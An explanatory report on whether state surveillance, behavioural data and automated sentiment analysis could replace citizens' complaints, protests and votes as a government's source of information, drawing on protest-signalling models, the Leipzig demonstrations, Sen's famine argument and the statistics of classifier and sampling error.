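# Whether surveillance and sentiment analysis can substitute for citizens' articulated voice

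## What is being proposed, and what would it replace?

Governments find out what is going wrong partly because people tell them. Residents complain to an office, sign petitions, testify before committees, march, or vote a party out. Each of these takes time and some skill with words, and in many countries it takes courage. Since the mid-2010s, several writers have suggested that a state with enough data could learn the same things without waiting for anyone to speak up. It would record how people move and spend, read what they write to one another, and use software to score their mood. The suggestion matters most for a governing AI, a hypothetical AI system that sets or carries out public policy with little human direction. Such a system might have no informal contact with people, which is how a human official who misreads the figures may still learn the truth.

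### The post-voting society

*Speculating radical futures* (2016), a short thought experiment from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, states the idea most plainly. It imagines a government that tracks everybody's movements and conversation. Officials notice that cyclists have begun cutting across a busy street, which looks risky in the data, or that the way people talk has changed enough to suggest that the law on inheritance tax needs rewording. Nobody has filed a complaint about either. The paper argues from these examples that a state that knows exactly what people do has less need to hold votes, since "actions can be considered a vote".

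The think tank had also used the idea in a scenario called the Garden. In it, turnout at Finnish municipal elections falls below 45 per cent some time after 2016. The government keeps general elections but uses them to ask how citizens' values have changed, and it decides more and more everyday matters using behavioural data. Citizens hold rights over their own data, and the algorithms are public, so people know how the state will interpret their behaviour.

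That last condition changes the proposal considerably. The essay suggests that residents who want a cycle route can simply start riding it to show the need. But someone who rides to work leaves a record by accident, while someone who rides a street so that planners will see it is sending a message, much as a demonstrator does. The essay doesn't distinguish between these cases, although accidental records require only sensors and deliberate ones also require people who understand the system, trust it and are willing to make the effort.

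The author was not advocating any of this, and answered "I don't know" to the question of whether such a future is possible or desirable. One of the essay's doubts is that real power in the Garden lies with the people who write the algorithms, who probably don't think of themselves as powerful. Somebody has to decide whether a new shortcut counts as a request for a crossing or as a traffic offence, and that decision determines what information reaches the government.

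The phrase then reached Germany. In 2016 and 2017 the federal ministry for the environment and building ran a dialogue on smart cities with about 70 representatives of government, research, business and civil society. In a talk there, Roope Mokka, a founder of Demos Helsinki, described six visions of what might follow once sensors have vanished into the surroundings. The last was the "post-voting society", in which behavioural data could replace democracy as society's system of feedback. Another was the "post-market society", which he included because a market transmits only the fact that somebody bought something, not why. Mokka expected sensors to do better. But a purchase is also behavioural data, and if it doesn't show a person's reasons, a record of a bicycle ride may not show them either.

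The dialogue produced a charter, but the charter does not endorse the talk. Its publisher, the federal institute for building and urban affairs known as BBSR, issued the documentation of the dialogue as a separate volume, according to the web page for BBSR's *Smart City Charter*. The German text, BBSR's *Smart City Charta* (2017), bars algorithms from replacing elected bodies or the responsibility of persons, and requires authorities to disclose the criteria behind automated decisions. It supports using sensors and data to improve city services, alongside better online tools for residents to report defects and bad junctions.

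By 2023 the phrase had entered the academic literature. In *Democracy by Design*, Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) mention a "post-choice, post-voting society" as the most extreme of the proposals for running societies on data. They are sceptical because algorithms may not be able to account for the social, cultural and ethical considerations in a decision. The idea began as a thought experiment, and by then people were proposing it, though no government had adopted it.

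A less dramatic version is much closer to practice. BBSR's *Die Weisheit der Vielen* (2017), a study that fed into the charter, presented nearly 400 experts with a set of theses about public participation. Its foreword notes that algorithms can already search online forums and report to city hall whether and how residents think about their city. The study expects planners to adopt opinion research based on big data, and its first recommendation to cities is to understand citizens better through such analysis. It leaves open how far data on travel and work can represent what residents prefer, and it presents these methods as an addition to hearings and votes.

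### Asimov's voter and Harari's dictators

Isaac Asimov imagined a good part of this in his 1955 story "Franchise". Computers had just begun to predict elections from a small number of votes, and the website Asimov Reviews reads the story as an extrapolation from that. The story is set in November 2008. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), a vast computer called Multivac absorbs most of the current information about the economy and politics and can almost work out the winner alone, but it cannot measure some social influences. It therefore selects one representative citizen, Norman Muller, and questions him. His answers complete the calculation, and nobody votes. The questioning lasts three hours and, according to the University of Sydney's *‘Franchise’ (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025), covers the price of eggs, his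 spending on petrol, his favourite colour and how often he mows the lawn.

Larson (2018), in *Who needs democracy when you have data?*, wrote that China was building an approximation of Multivac. To explain the motive, she quoted the political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, who said that the centre of any authoritarian regime has trouble finding out what goes on at lower levels and across society.

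In the story, Muller talks for three hours but cannot raise a subject himself. If Multivac has no question about a problem in his town, that problem will not affect the result unless it happens to influence his answers to other questions, such as the one about eggs. Still, Asimov thought that even a machine with nearly all the data would have to question someone, and the Garden scenario also keeps an election to ask people about values, so neither imagined future relies on surveillance alone.

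The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the idea its most influential political form. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Concentration was inefficient with twentieth-century technology because nobody could process all the information fast enough, and Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. He argues that AI removes this limit. Machine learning also improves with more data, so a state that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million. Harari concludes that concentration, once a handicap for authoritarian regimes, may become their decisive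 advantage. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have since disputed this conclusion.

Much depends on the word "available". Harari explains the Soviet failure as too much information for too few clerks to process. If the deeper problem was that people kept things from the centre, or that nobody had written them down, a faster processor would still have the same poor input. His most convincing example is that a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced would gain an immense lead in genetics. That seems right, but a DNA sample doesn't depend on what the patient dares to say. His example closer to politics is an imagined North Korean bracelet that registers anger when the wearer looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un. Even if it worked perfectly, the police would learn only that the wearer was angry, not whether the cause was the rations, a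 brother's arrest or a dam about to fail. In Harari's account, the wearer could be in the gulag the next day.

### The case for watching

The best arguments for substitution start from the considerable failings of articulated voice. Elections happen every few years and reduce all of a person's opinions to one mark on a ballot. Complaints come from people with the time and confidence to make them. The German charter raises this concern and asks for forms of participation in which the already articulate parts of the population do not settle the outcome in advance. A ticket reader records a night cleaner as readily as a retired lawyer who writes to the council every month.

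Sensors also collect data continuously. Once they are installed, covering another day or another person costs almost nothing, whereas the tenth public hearing costs about as much as the first. A tenant who is afraid of her landlord, or a villager who is afraid of the local party secretary, can be included in the data without having to speak in public. This looks like the greatest advantage for a ruler who wants to know about frightened people.

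A weakness of being counted is that it is safe only if whoever holds the data cannot, or will not, identify the person behind the reading. An anonymous count of empty seats on a bus meets that condition, but a record of a named person's pulse, like the one Harari's bracelet would keep, does not.

Automated sensing should also be compared with citizens' voice as offices actually receive it, because comparing it with an ideal town meeting is unfair. *Governing by Algorithm*, a Liberal Currents essay on smart cities, points out that the human official whom people now miss was often a gatekeeper, managing a queue that many citizens were unable to wait in.

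Liberal Currents describes city governments that automate parts of their administration, such as traffic control, police patrols and the screening of welfare applicants, while elected leaders stay in office. Rule by an AI that makes all policy is still hypothetical.

Much of that automation does not replace anything citizens said. Software that schedules inspections does what a manager used to do with a spreadsheet, and the public had no part in that either. But where a platform now sorts complaints automatically or an algorithm screens applicants, people used to be able to explain themselves, so if substitution loses information, it will lose it there.

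### Terms

One bus route is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | On the bus route |
|---|---|---|
| Articulated voice | Speech or action by which people knowingly tell those in power that something is wrong and, usually, why | A passenger writes to the council that the 6.10 keeps failing to turn up and that she has lost pay over it |
| Exit | Leaving or ceasing to use something instead of complaining about it (the economist Albert Hirschman's term) | She gives up on the bus and buys a used car |
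| Behavioural trace | A record left by what people do, not addressed to anyone | Her travel card goes quiet in March |
| Passive sensing | Collecting traces, images or readings without asking people anything | A camera counts heads at the stop |
| Revealed preference | A preference inferred from what someone chose among the options available | The operator concludes that she would rather drive |
| Sentiment analysis | Automatic scoring of text, speech or faces as positive, negative or showing a given emotion | Software marks her post about the bus as negative |
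| Preference falsification | Expressing in public a view other than one's private one because of social or political pressure (the economist Timur Kuran's term) | A driver assures his manager that the new timetable works |

Exit leaves traces, so a government that watches closely can see people leave even if they never write a letter, but it may misread why they left. A passenger who switches from the bus to a car might have preferred a punctual bus, but none was available. If the operator infers that she prefers cars to buses, more travel-card data would not correct the mistake. Sentiment analysis uses material that is partly speech and partly trace. The passenger's post consists of words and may give reasons, but she wrote it for her friends. It becomes articulated voice only if she meant the council to read it, and a post that tags the mayor is hard to classify.

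### What voice does

Her letter to the council reports a missing bus and puts pressure on the councillors, who know that enough such letters can turn into lost votes. She also writes as someone to whom the council owes an answer. A perfect network of sensors might report the missing bus without creating that pressure or recognising her right to an answer. Whether people should accept that is a question about power and legitimacy. The narrower question here is what information reaches the ruler. The two questions can't be separated completely, since officials may read a letter carefully only because of the pressure behind it. This report therefore discusses pressure and the right to an answer only where they alter what a government learns.

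"Information" is too coarse a word for the test, though. The letter carries several kinds, and a data source could be very good at one and useless at another:

- How much discontent there is, and where. How many passengers are unhappy with the service, and on which stretch of the route?
- How intense it is. A passenger who grumbles and a passenger who is about to lose her job may leave the same gap in the ticket data.
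- Its reasons. People may avoid a bus because it is late, because the fare went up, or because a man at the stop frightens them, and each calls for a different repair.
- New claims of injustice. Somebody argues that an arrangement which everyone had accepted is wrong, for instance that a bus with steps shuts out people in wheelchairs. Before anyone makes the argument, an operator may see only a group that doesn't travel much.
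- Problems that nobody measures. Exhaust fumes leak into the back of the bus, on a route where no one has ever installed an air monitor.

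## What does a government learn from complaint and protest?

The council learns what is wrong with the 6.10 bus from the passenger's letter, but when she switches to a car, it learns at most that it has lost a customer. Albert Hirschman built a theory on this difference in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). As the economist Susan Helper recounts, he started from the worsening service of the Nigerian state railway and asked how people respond when an organisation declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can use voice, which he defined broadly as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs.

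### A railway and its lost customers

Lorries were taking the railway's freight, even on long hauls that should have suited trains. A firm that loses business normally has to improve, so Hirschman was puzzled that the railway didn't. He gave two reasons. The managers could cover their losses from the public treasury, so falling revenue did not frighten them. And the shippers who minded the delays most, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries, so the railway lost the customers best able to tell it what was wrong.

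Railway Technology dates the decline from as early as 1964, and BusinessDay reports that freight fell from three million tons in 1960 to 15,000 in 2005, or about five lorry-loads a day. Passenger numbers fell over the same period from three million a year to 500,000. Anyone could see from these figures that customers were leaving, but not why, because late trains, theft from wagons, high charges or better roads could each have produced a similar decline.

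Hirschman's contrast assumes that complainers know what is wrong. A groundnut trader knows that his sacks arrived three weeks late, but he can't see that the workshop has run out of spare parts. He can tell the managers why he is leaving, which the freight figures don't show, but they still have to find the cause of the delay themselves. Many people neither leave nor complain. *Silence and Voice in Nigeria’s Hybrid Urban Water Markets* studies households in Lagos and Benin City, where a state utility competes with other sellers, and treats silence as a response alongside voice. If a silent household keeps buying the utility's water, the utility has neither a complaint nor a lost customer to learn from.

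### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures face a similar choice between looking for trouble and waiting to hear about it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee the agencies that carry out its laws. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what the agencies do, through documents, studies and hearings, to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, and then it waits for someone to object. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly come to rely on fire alarms, and that critics who saw few patrols had mistaken this for neglect. Patrols use up time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and because they cover only a sample, they can miss the violations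 that voters mind most.

Surveillance is a kind of patrol, because the state decides where to look and what to look for, whether it counts heads at a bus stop or scores the mood of online posts. Complaint and protest are alarms, because the affected people choose the subject and the moment. Part of the 1984 argument is weaker now, since extending a sensor network to one more street costs little and the network need not rely on a sample.

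Another part of McCubbins and Schwartz's argument has held up better. They observed that laws often state their goals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until somebody complains. Congress can then respond to the complaint by spelling out what it wants. Patrolling for violations, whether by staff or by software, requires some description of a violation in advance.

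Alarms work only if someone close to the problem notices it, knows where to report it and expects an answer. In practice, the alarms that reach Congress tend to come from particular groups. Hall and Miler (2008) call those who sound them "disaffected interests", and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees often respond because oversight makes them look good to interest groups and constituents. A group with a lobbyist in Washington is therefore much more likely to get Congress's attention than scattered people with a worse problem.

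The group may also be exaggerating, so legislators who hear an alarm from someone with a stake in the outcome need a reason to believe it. Ten years after the original article, *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) returned to a dispute between scholars who assumed that expert bureaucrats would systematically mislead legislators and those who assumed that oversight was enough to stop them.

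### Why a crowd can be credible

One such reason is that speaking up cost the person something. A costly signal is an act that gives credible evidence of a belief because the actor pays for it, as someone does who loses a day's wages to stand in the rain outside the town hall. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out what a leader can infer when many people pay that price at once. Her model goes roughly like this:

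1. A leader has to keep a policy or change it, and doesn't know how much harm it does. Each citizen knows a little about that from private experience.
2. Protest is costly, and everyone would like others to do it for them. Some people march anyway, because there is a chance that their presence will tip the decision and they care enough about the result.
3. Some people with extreme views march whatever their experience has been, to push the leader their way. Others with extreme views stay at home, hoping that an uninformed leader will make the choice they want.
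4. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins also stay at home. The rest, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, let their own experience decide whether they march.
5. The leader knows all this, subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd, and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates passes a critical threshold.

Suppose that 2,000 people in a city turn out for almost every demonstration, and another 100,000 would march against a new housing rule only if it had hurt them badly. The rule will have badly hurt 1 per cent of this second group if it is mostly harmless and 15 per cent if it is harmful, so the mayor expects about 1,000 of them to march in the first case and 15,000 in the second. She decides to drop the rule if more than 8,000 people march besides the regulars. If 2,500 people come, she subtracts the 2,000 regulars, gets 500, and keeps the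 rule. If 20,000 come, she gets 18,000 and drops it. The second crowd is eight times the size of the first but has 36 times as many people whose attendance is evidence about the rule.

The size of a crowd therefore matters less than how far it exceeds what the leader expected. Where almost nobody dares to march, a few hundred new protesters may alarm a leader, which may explain why the Chinese government backed down on Covid controls after the protests of 2022.

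The mayor's sum depends on knowing the figure of 2,000. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, examined what happens when the policymaker isn't sure how many people would have come regardless. In their model a protest is informative to the extent that this ratio is large:

(expected turnout if the policy is bad − expected turnout if it is good) ÷ spread in the number of activists

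In the city, the numerator is 14,000. If the number of regulars varies by about 500 from one march to the next, the ratio is 28 and the mayor is very unlikely to misread the turnout. If rival parties bus in supporters, so that the number varies by 10,000, the ratio falls to 1.4, and a crowd of 20,000 may mean only that the parties bused in a lot of people.

Ekmekci and Lauermann found that the loss of information can be sudden. Once the noise is great enough, the leader stops reacting to turnout. People with something to report then have less reason to come, and their absence gives the leader even less reason to heed the crowd. They point out that politicians often attack protests as noise of this kind. Donald Trump claimed that people demonstrating against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court had been paid, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the Gezi Park protesters looters. US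 senators worry that some of the phone calls to their offices come from bots.

Protest does not always have to be difficult or risky to be informative, though. In the same model, even if protesting takes almost no effort or risk, everything the citizens know can still reach the policymaker, provided that they are well enough informed and the policymaker wants nearly what they want. Effort and risk improve communication when the two sides' preferences are far apart. A ruler who shared the citizens' aims could therefore learn a good deal from a free online poll, but one they distrusted would need to see them protest in the street.

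*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) gives a small example suggesting that a leader can infer very little from the absence of protest. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 from a new regime, and each has a private cost of revolting between 0 and 1. People revolt if their cost is below a cut-off, which has to equal the chance that one more rebel would make the difference. Three cut-offs meet that condition: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. At the highest, the revolt succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. At the middle one it succeeds about once in 200 times, and at zero nobody revolts. The ten people have the same grievances in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

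### Leipzig

East Germany had looked quiet for a long time. According to Lohmann, half a million people took part in a revolt in June 1953, the state put it down violently, and no mass demonstration followed until 1989. That year, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig on Monday 4 September, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke puts the march of 25 September at about 5,000 people (*September 25, 1989*) and that of 2 October at up to 20,000 (*October 2, 1989*).

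The authorities expected violence on 9 October and massed their forces. Some 70,000 people came and local leaders chose restraint, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) estimated the crowd at only 50,000, so the headcount was uncertain. Eight days later, the politburo removed the head of state, Erich Honecker, according to the broadcaster DW. Turnout in Leipzig peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell that week.

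Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people act after learning from the actions of those before them. She argues that the crowds made public some of what individuals had privately known about the regime. In her view, the regime could not last once this knowledge was common, and the demonstrations faded because people had little more to learn from them.

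This supports the model, but mostly as an account of what citizens learned from each other. It is harder to establish whether the rulers learned much from the crowds. Lohmann notes that an East German research institute had been polling young people anonymously, often in samples of more than a thousand, and that the public was mostly unaware of the results. So the state may already have held a fair amount of the information the marches spread.

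The East German government could also learn from emigration. Tens of thousands of people left through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1989, and this led more of those who stayed to protest openly, according to the Leipzig museum. In Nigeria, complaints had been lost when the most dissatisfied customers left, while in East Germany exit and voice strengthened each other. But the number of emigrants did not show whether people wanted better wages, to join relatives in Hamburg or a different government. Protesters stated their demands, and on 16 October the Los Angeles Times reporter saw them carrying banners for free elections, unrestricted travel and free media.

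The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp disagreed with Lohmann about why people marched. He and two colleagues had surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and concluded that protesters marched because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and that answering a survey, unlike marching, requires no sacrifice. Opp answered that researchers can learn far more about the protesters' attitudes from survey data than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input.

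Her objection about hindsight seems strong. But if Opp is even partly right, turnout measures optimism along with grievance, and a leader would have to account for both. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* describes two field experiments in Germany in which researchers gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement high or low official estimates of the coming turnout. When supporters expected a larger crowd on their own side, those on the left became more willing to attend and those on the right less willing. The researchers think that social motives are stronger on the left. A crowd of 20,000 from one movement may therefore not represent the same amount of discontent as a crowd of 20,000 from the other.

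### Famine and the missing grain

The best-known claim about how open criticism helps a government comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Insurance Against Famine* (1998), he holds that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent country with regular elections, opposition parties and newspapers free to question policy. Rulers who face elections have a motive to act, and they can learn from a free press where help is needed.

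Sen's main contrast is China during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958. He estimates that the famine that followed killed close to 30 million people. The government believed its local officials' cheerful reports, and as the famine neared its peak, it thought it had 100 million metric tons more grain than it did.

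*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), traces how this happened. Mao had punished cautious leaders and promoted enthusiastic ones, so officials competed to announce extraordinary harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September Guangdong was claiming 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces for which the draft gives figures over-reported their 1958 output, by between 13.4 per cent (Jilin) and 307.8 per cent (Shandong).

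These numbers misled the government, which worried about having too much grain. It cut the area sown from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, and exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain that year. It had no independent check on the numbers because the state controlled the media, local officials staged the inspection tours, and grain markets were closed, so no price could rise to reveal a shortage.

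Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew about the famine from what it did with grain. Beijing decided how much to take out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. In the provincial data, officials were already selling back more grain in 1959 where the famine was worse. Beijing did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961, after more than 15 million people had died. Provincial officials, whose careers depended on not reporting the famine, had the information throughout but did not pass it on to Beijing.

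Meng, Qian and Yared put less weight on lying. They attribute the famine to a procurement system with fixed quotas, run by a central government with limited ability to collect and respond to new information. In both accounts, the rulers lacked timely news. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes Mao's later remark that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

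But the missing fact was a quantity of grain, which can be measured without a free press. Satellite estimates of the harvest, had they existed, would have bypassed the provincial officials, though Mao might not have believed the estimates. The Great Leap is therefore stronger evidence against relying on subordinates' reports than for voice in particular.

Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) challenges Sen's claim by pointing out that Kenya had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. Sen could accept that there are other ways to prevent famine. The Indian state of Bihar is a harder case for him. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that it suffered a famine in 1966–67, under a free press and an elected government. One survey found that food intake there had dropped from 2,200 calories per person per day to nearly 1,200, and registered deaths in 1967 were 34 per cent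 higher than in 1968. Even so, the authorities declared a famine while it was still going on, which Beijing had not done.

A government may also know about hunger and do nothing. In *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue that a government seeking support can rationally let people starve if relief would lose it more support among the unaffected, through taxes or food prices, than it would gain. In *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, Massing (2003) described Indian families eating bark and grass while the state held a surplus of more than 50 million tons of grain. These cases count against the political half of Sen's argument but not the informational half, because nobody had hidden the hunger.

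Southern Sudan also weakens the informational half of the argument. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press during the famine of 1986–89, but southerners had few seats in the assembly and, as Myhrvold-Hanssen recounts, the press largely disregarded them. He adds that newspapers report a sudden disaster more readily than permanent undernourishment, because an unchanging figure is not news. But in Nigeria in 1973–74, a relatively free press helped bring aid to the drought-stricken north even though the government was hardly pluralist. Newspapers can evidently inform people about a famine even where rulers don't have to fear the voters.

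### When complaint and protest mislead

Complaint and protest give governments a biased picture of people's problems, and the neglect of southern Sudan is an extreme case. People who complain are rarely a fair sample of those affected, and the number of complaints from a district depends on who lives there as well as on what is broken. Protest is similarly biased towards the organised. *Protest without Romance* examined protest across US counties and found more of it where traditional organisations such as NGOs, or online networks, were stronger. The traditional organisations in particular affected whether grievances turned into protest, so the number of demonstrations in a county partly reflects the strength of its NGOs.

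A movement's leaders can also distort its message. Chen and Suen (2019) model an opposition leader who knows more than the followers about how bad things are and has an incentive to exaggerate. Because followers know this, the leader has to adopt a more radical programme to convince them that change is necessary, even though radicalism lowers the chance of success and deters moderates from joining the leadership. A government that read the programme as a list of what the average follower wanted would overestimate how radical the followers were.

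A large crowd can also be wrong. When people take their cue from those who marched before them, an early mistake can spread, and Ellis and Fender (2011), in *Information Cascades and Revolutionary Regime Transitions*, show that the resulting upheaval can leave everyone worse off. The leader in Lohmann's model can subtract people who would have marched anyway, but it is much harder to subtract those who came in good faith because they had misread an earlier crowd.

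Since Lohmann wrote, social media have reduced the effort needed to signal discontent through protest. *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) studies the Yellow Vests, the French movement that began in 2018. Easy online mobilisation helped to bring out large crowds at first, and it showed both how many people were ready to protest and how many of them were radicals. It also let the radicals coordinate, and their violence drove the moderates away. A minister who watched only the size of the crowds could have mistaken the moderates' departure for satisfaction.

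## How accurately does sentiment analysis measure public opinion?

To learn more than the size of the crowds, a minister could have read the Yellow Vests' online posts. But nobody can read millions of posts, so a government needs software to turn them into a percentage.

Suppose a town council wants to know what residents think of its plan to replace the 6.10 bus with a minibus that passengers book in advance. It collects posts from whichever platforms allow it, then filters them by topic. The filter usually relies on keywords, so it misses a post like "stranded again, thanks a lot", which doesn't mention a bus. Software scores each remaining post, and the council adds up the scores and finds, say, that 62 per cent are hostile. Finally, it adjusts the total to match the town's population. If people under 30 write half the posts but make up a fifth of the town, each of their posts should count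 as 0.4 of a post and everyone else's as 1.6.

The scoring step has changed most. Early systems used word lists to count the positive and negative words in a post. Later classifiers learned from thousands of hand-labelled examples. Researchers now often give a language model written instructions instead. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), for instance, prompted open-source language models to judge where Reddit posts and comments stood on the building of data centres, and compared each model's labels with those two experts assigned to a subset by hand. This is the usual test, and it shows whether a model reads a post as an expert would, but not whether the expert understood the writer or whether people on Reddit think like people who live next to a data centre.

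### Tone and position

The data centre study measured stance rather than sentiment. Stance detection automatically classifies a text as for or against a named target, whereas sentiment analysis scores its tone. Three invented posts about the bus show how much the two can differ.

| Post | Tone according to a word list | Position on the minibus plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Soaked again. The 6.10 is a disgrace, scrap it." | Negative | For |
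| "Brilliant, a bus I have to book the night before. Perfect for a nurse on call." | Positive | Against |
| "Lovely driver on the 6.10, always a smile." | Positive | Unknown |

Of the three residents, one supports the council's plan, one opposes it, and one hasn't mentioned it, but a council that judged them by tone would conclude that two were happy with it. Software that recognises sarcasm would classify the tone of the nurse's post correctly. It would not help with the soaked passenger, whose tone is negative but who wants what the council is proposing. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a similar example, "The policy is harsh but necessary", and reports that language models are getting better at judging stance on new targets with few or no labelled examples.

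Some posts are hard for anyone to judge. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), Joseph, Shugars and colleagues hand-labelled tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, vaccines and Covid lockdowns. When both labellers were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. But neither was very confident about 61 per cent of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on those was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many of the tweets that mentioned homeschooling came from exhausted parents, many of whom still thought the lockdowns necessary. Lockdowns also combined several measures, so a person could support closing restaurants but oppose closing schools, which a single label of "for" or "against" cannot record.

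### From labels to a percentage

Even if every post has a clear answer, a classifier will get some of them wrong, and its mistakes affect the total in a predictable way. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves alone. Then:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

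*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used Zephyr, a small open language model from 2023, to find hateful tweets in a collection where 43.0 per cent were hateful. Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0 per cent, even though it missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out because each made up about 13.6 per cent of the collection.

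The errors would stop cancelling out as soon as the true share of hateful tweets changed. If only 10 per cent of the tweets were hateful, a model with the same error rates would classify 28 per cent as hateful, and if 80 per cent were, it would classify 60 per cent as hateful. Over time, a true fall of 33 points would appear as a fall of less than 15. Such misclassification pulls results towards the middle, so a government that relied on the raw figures would underestimate how fast opinion was moving.

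If the council knows the error rates, it can run the sum backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed 28.35 per cent, this gives (0.2835 − 0.239) ÷ 0.445, which is 10 per cent again. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), it removes the bias if the error rates are known. But dividing by 0.445 also more than doubles the random error in the observed share. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier is no better than guessing and no correction is possible.

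Estimating the classifier's error rates requires hand-labelled posts that resemble the ones the council wants to measure. If a scandal makes people more sarcastic, the classifier will miss more hostile posts than it did last month, and last month's correction will no longer be right. The correction also fixes only the total and doesn't show which posts the software misclassified, so an official who wants to know which estate the angry passengers live on still has an uncorrected list.

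Sentiment analysis is least accurate for rare complaints, which include the early signs of a problem that a government is looking for. Suppose that five posts in every thousand report exhaust fumes leaking into the bus, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 24 posts in a thousand, and fewer than five of those will be about fumes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* finds the same pattern in content that breaks a platform's rules: when a category is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the share of real cases the model misses.

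More elaborate corrections also have drawbacks. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested methods that combine a language model's labels with 100 or 1,000 human ones. The best of them reduced false findings to about the same rate as using the human labels alone. However, they raised the risk of missing a real effect by up to 60 percentage points compared with pooling the human and machine labels. A council using these methods to compare two districts would therefore be more likely to overlook a real difference between them.

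*Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to study hostility towards homeless people, reports that the researchers' municipal partners cared whether a monitor inflated the rate of "not in my backyard" attitudes, and the usual agreement scores can hide such inflation. The study also treats the rule for combining several models as part of the measuring instrument. If a city uses three models and counts a post as hostile when any one of them flags it, the measured rate will be higher than if all three have to agree, even though residents' opinions are the same.

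### Who is posting

So far the mistakes have all been about posts that the council has collected. Most residents will not have posted anything about the bus, and those who did may differ from the rest. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the resulting error in an average:

error = correlation between responding and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion

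Here f is the share of the population that the data cover. The correlation is zero if people's opinions are unrelated to whether they respond. The standard deviation measures how divided people are, and is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly.

Meng applied this formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the major polls together might have collected about 2.3 million responses, or 1 per cent of eligible voters. If half the electorate supports Trump and his supporters are slightly more reluctant to answer, with 0.95 per cent responding compared with 1.05 per cent of everyone else, the correlation between supporting Trump and responding is about −0.005. With f, the fraction who respond, at 0.01, the square root is √99, or about 9.95. Multiplying −0.005 by 9.95 and by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives about −0.025, so the combined polls would put Trump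 on 47.5 per cent when his true support is 50.

A simple random sample of 400 people is typically off by the same 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, when the correct figure is about 5. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong estimate.

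The combined poll was hypothetical, but Meng estimated the correlation from real data by comparing a large election survey with the votes. He could do this only because the election had taken place. A dataset includes only people who responded, so it contains no direct evidence of how they differ from everyone else.

The last step of the council's procedure, giving some people's posts more weight, is meant to correct this, and it often helps. But to be as good as a random sample of the about 137 million people who voted in 2016, the data would need a correlation of roughly 0.00008, and Meng doubts that estimated weights can get it close to that low.

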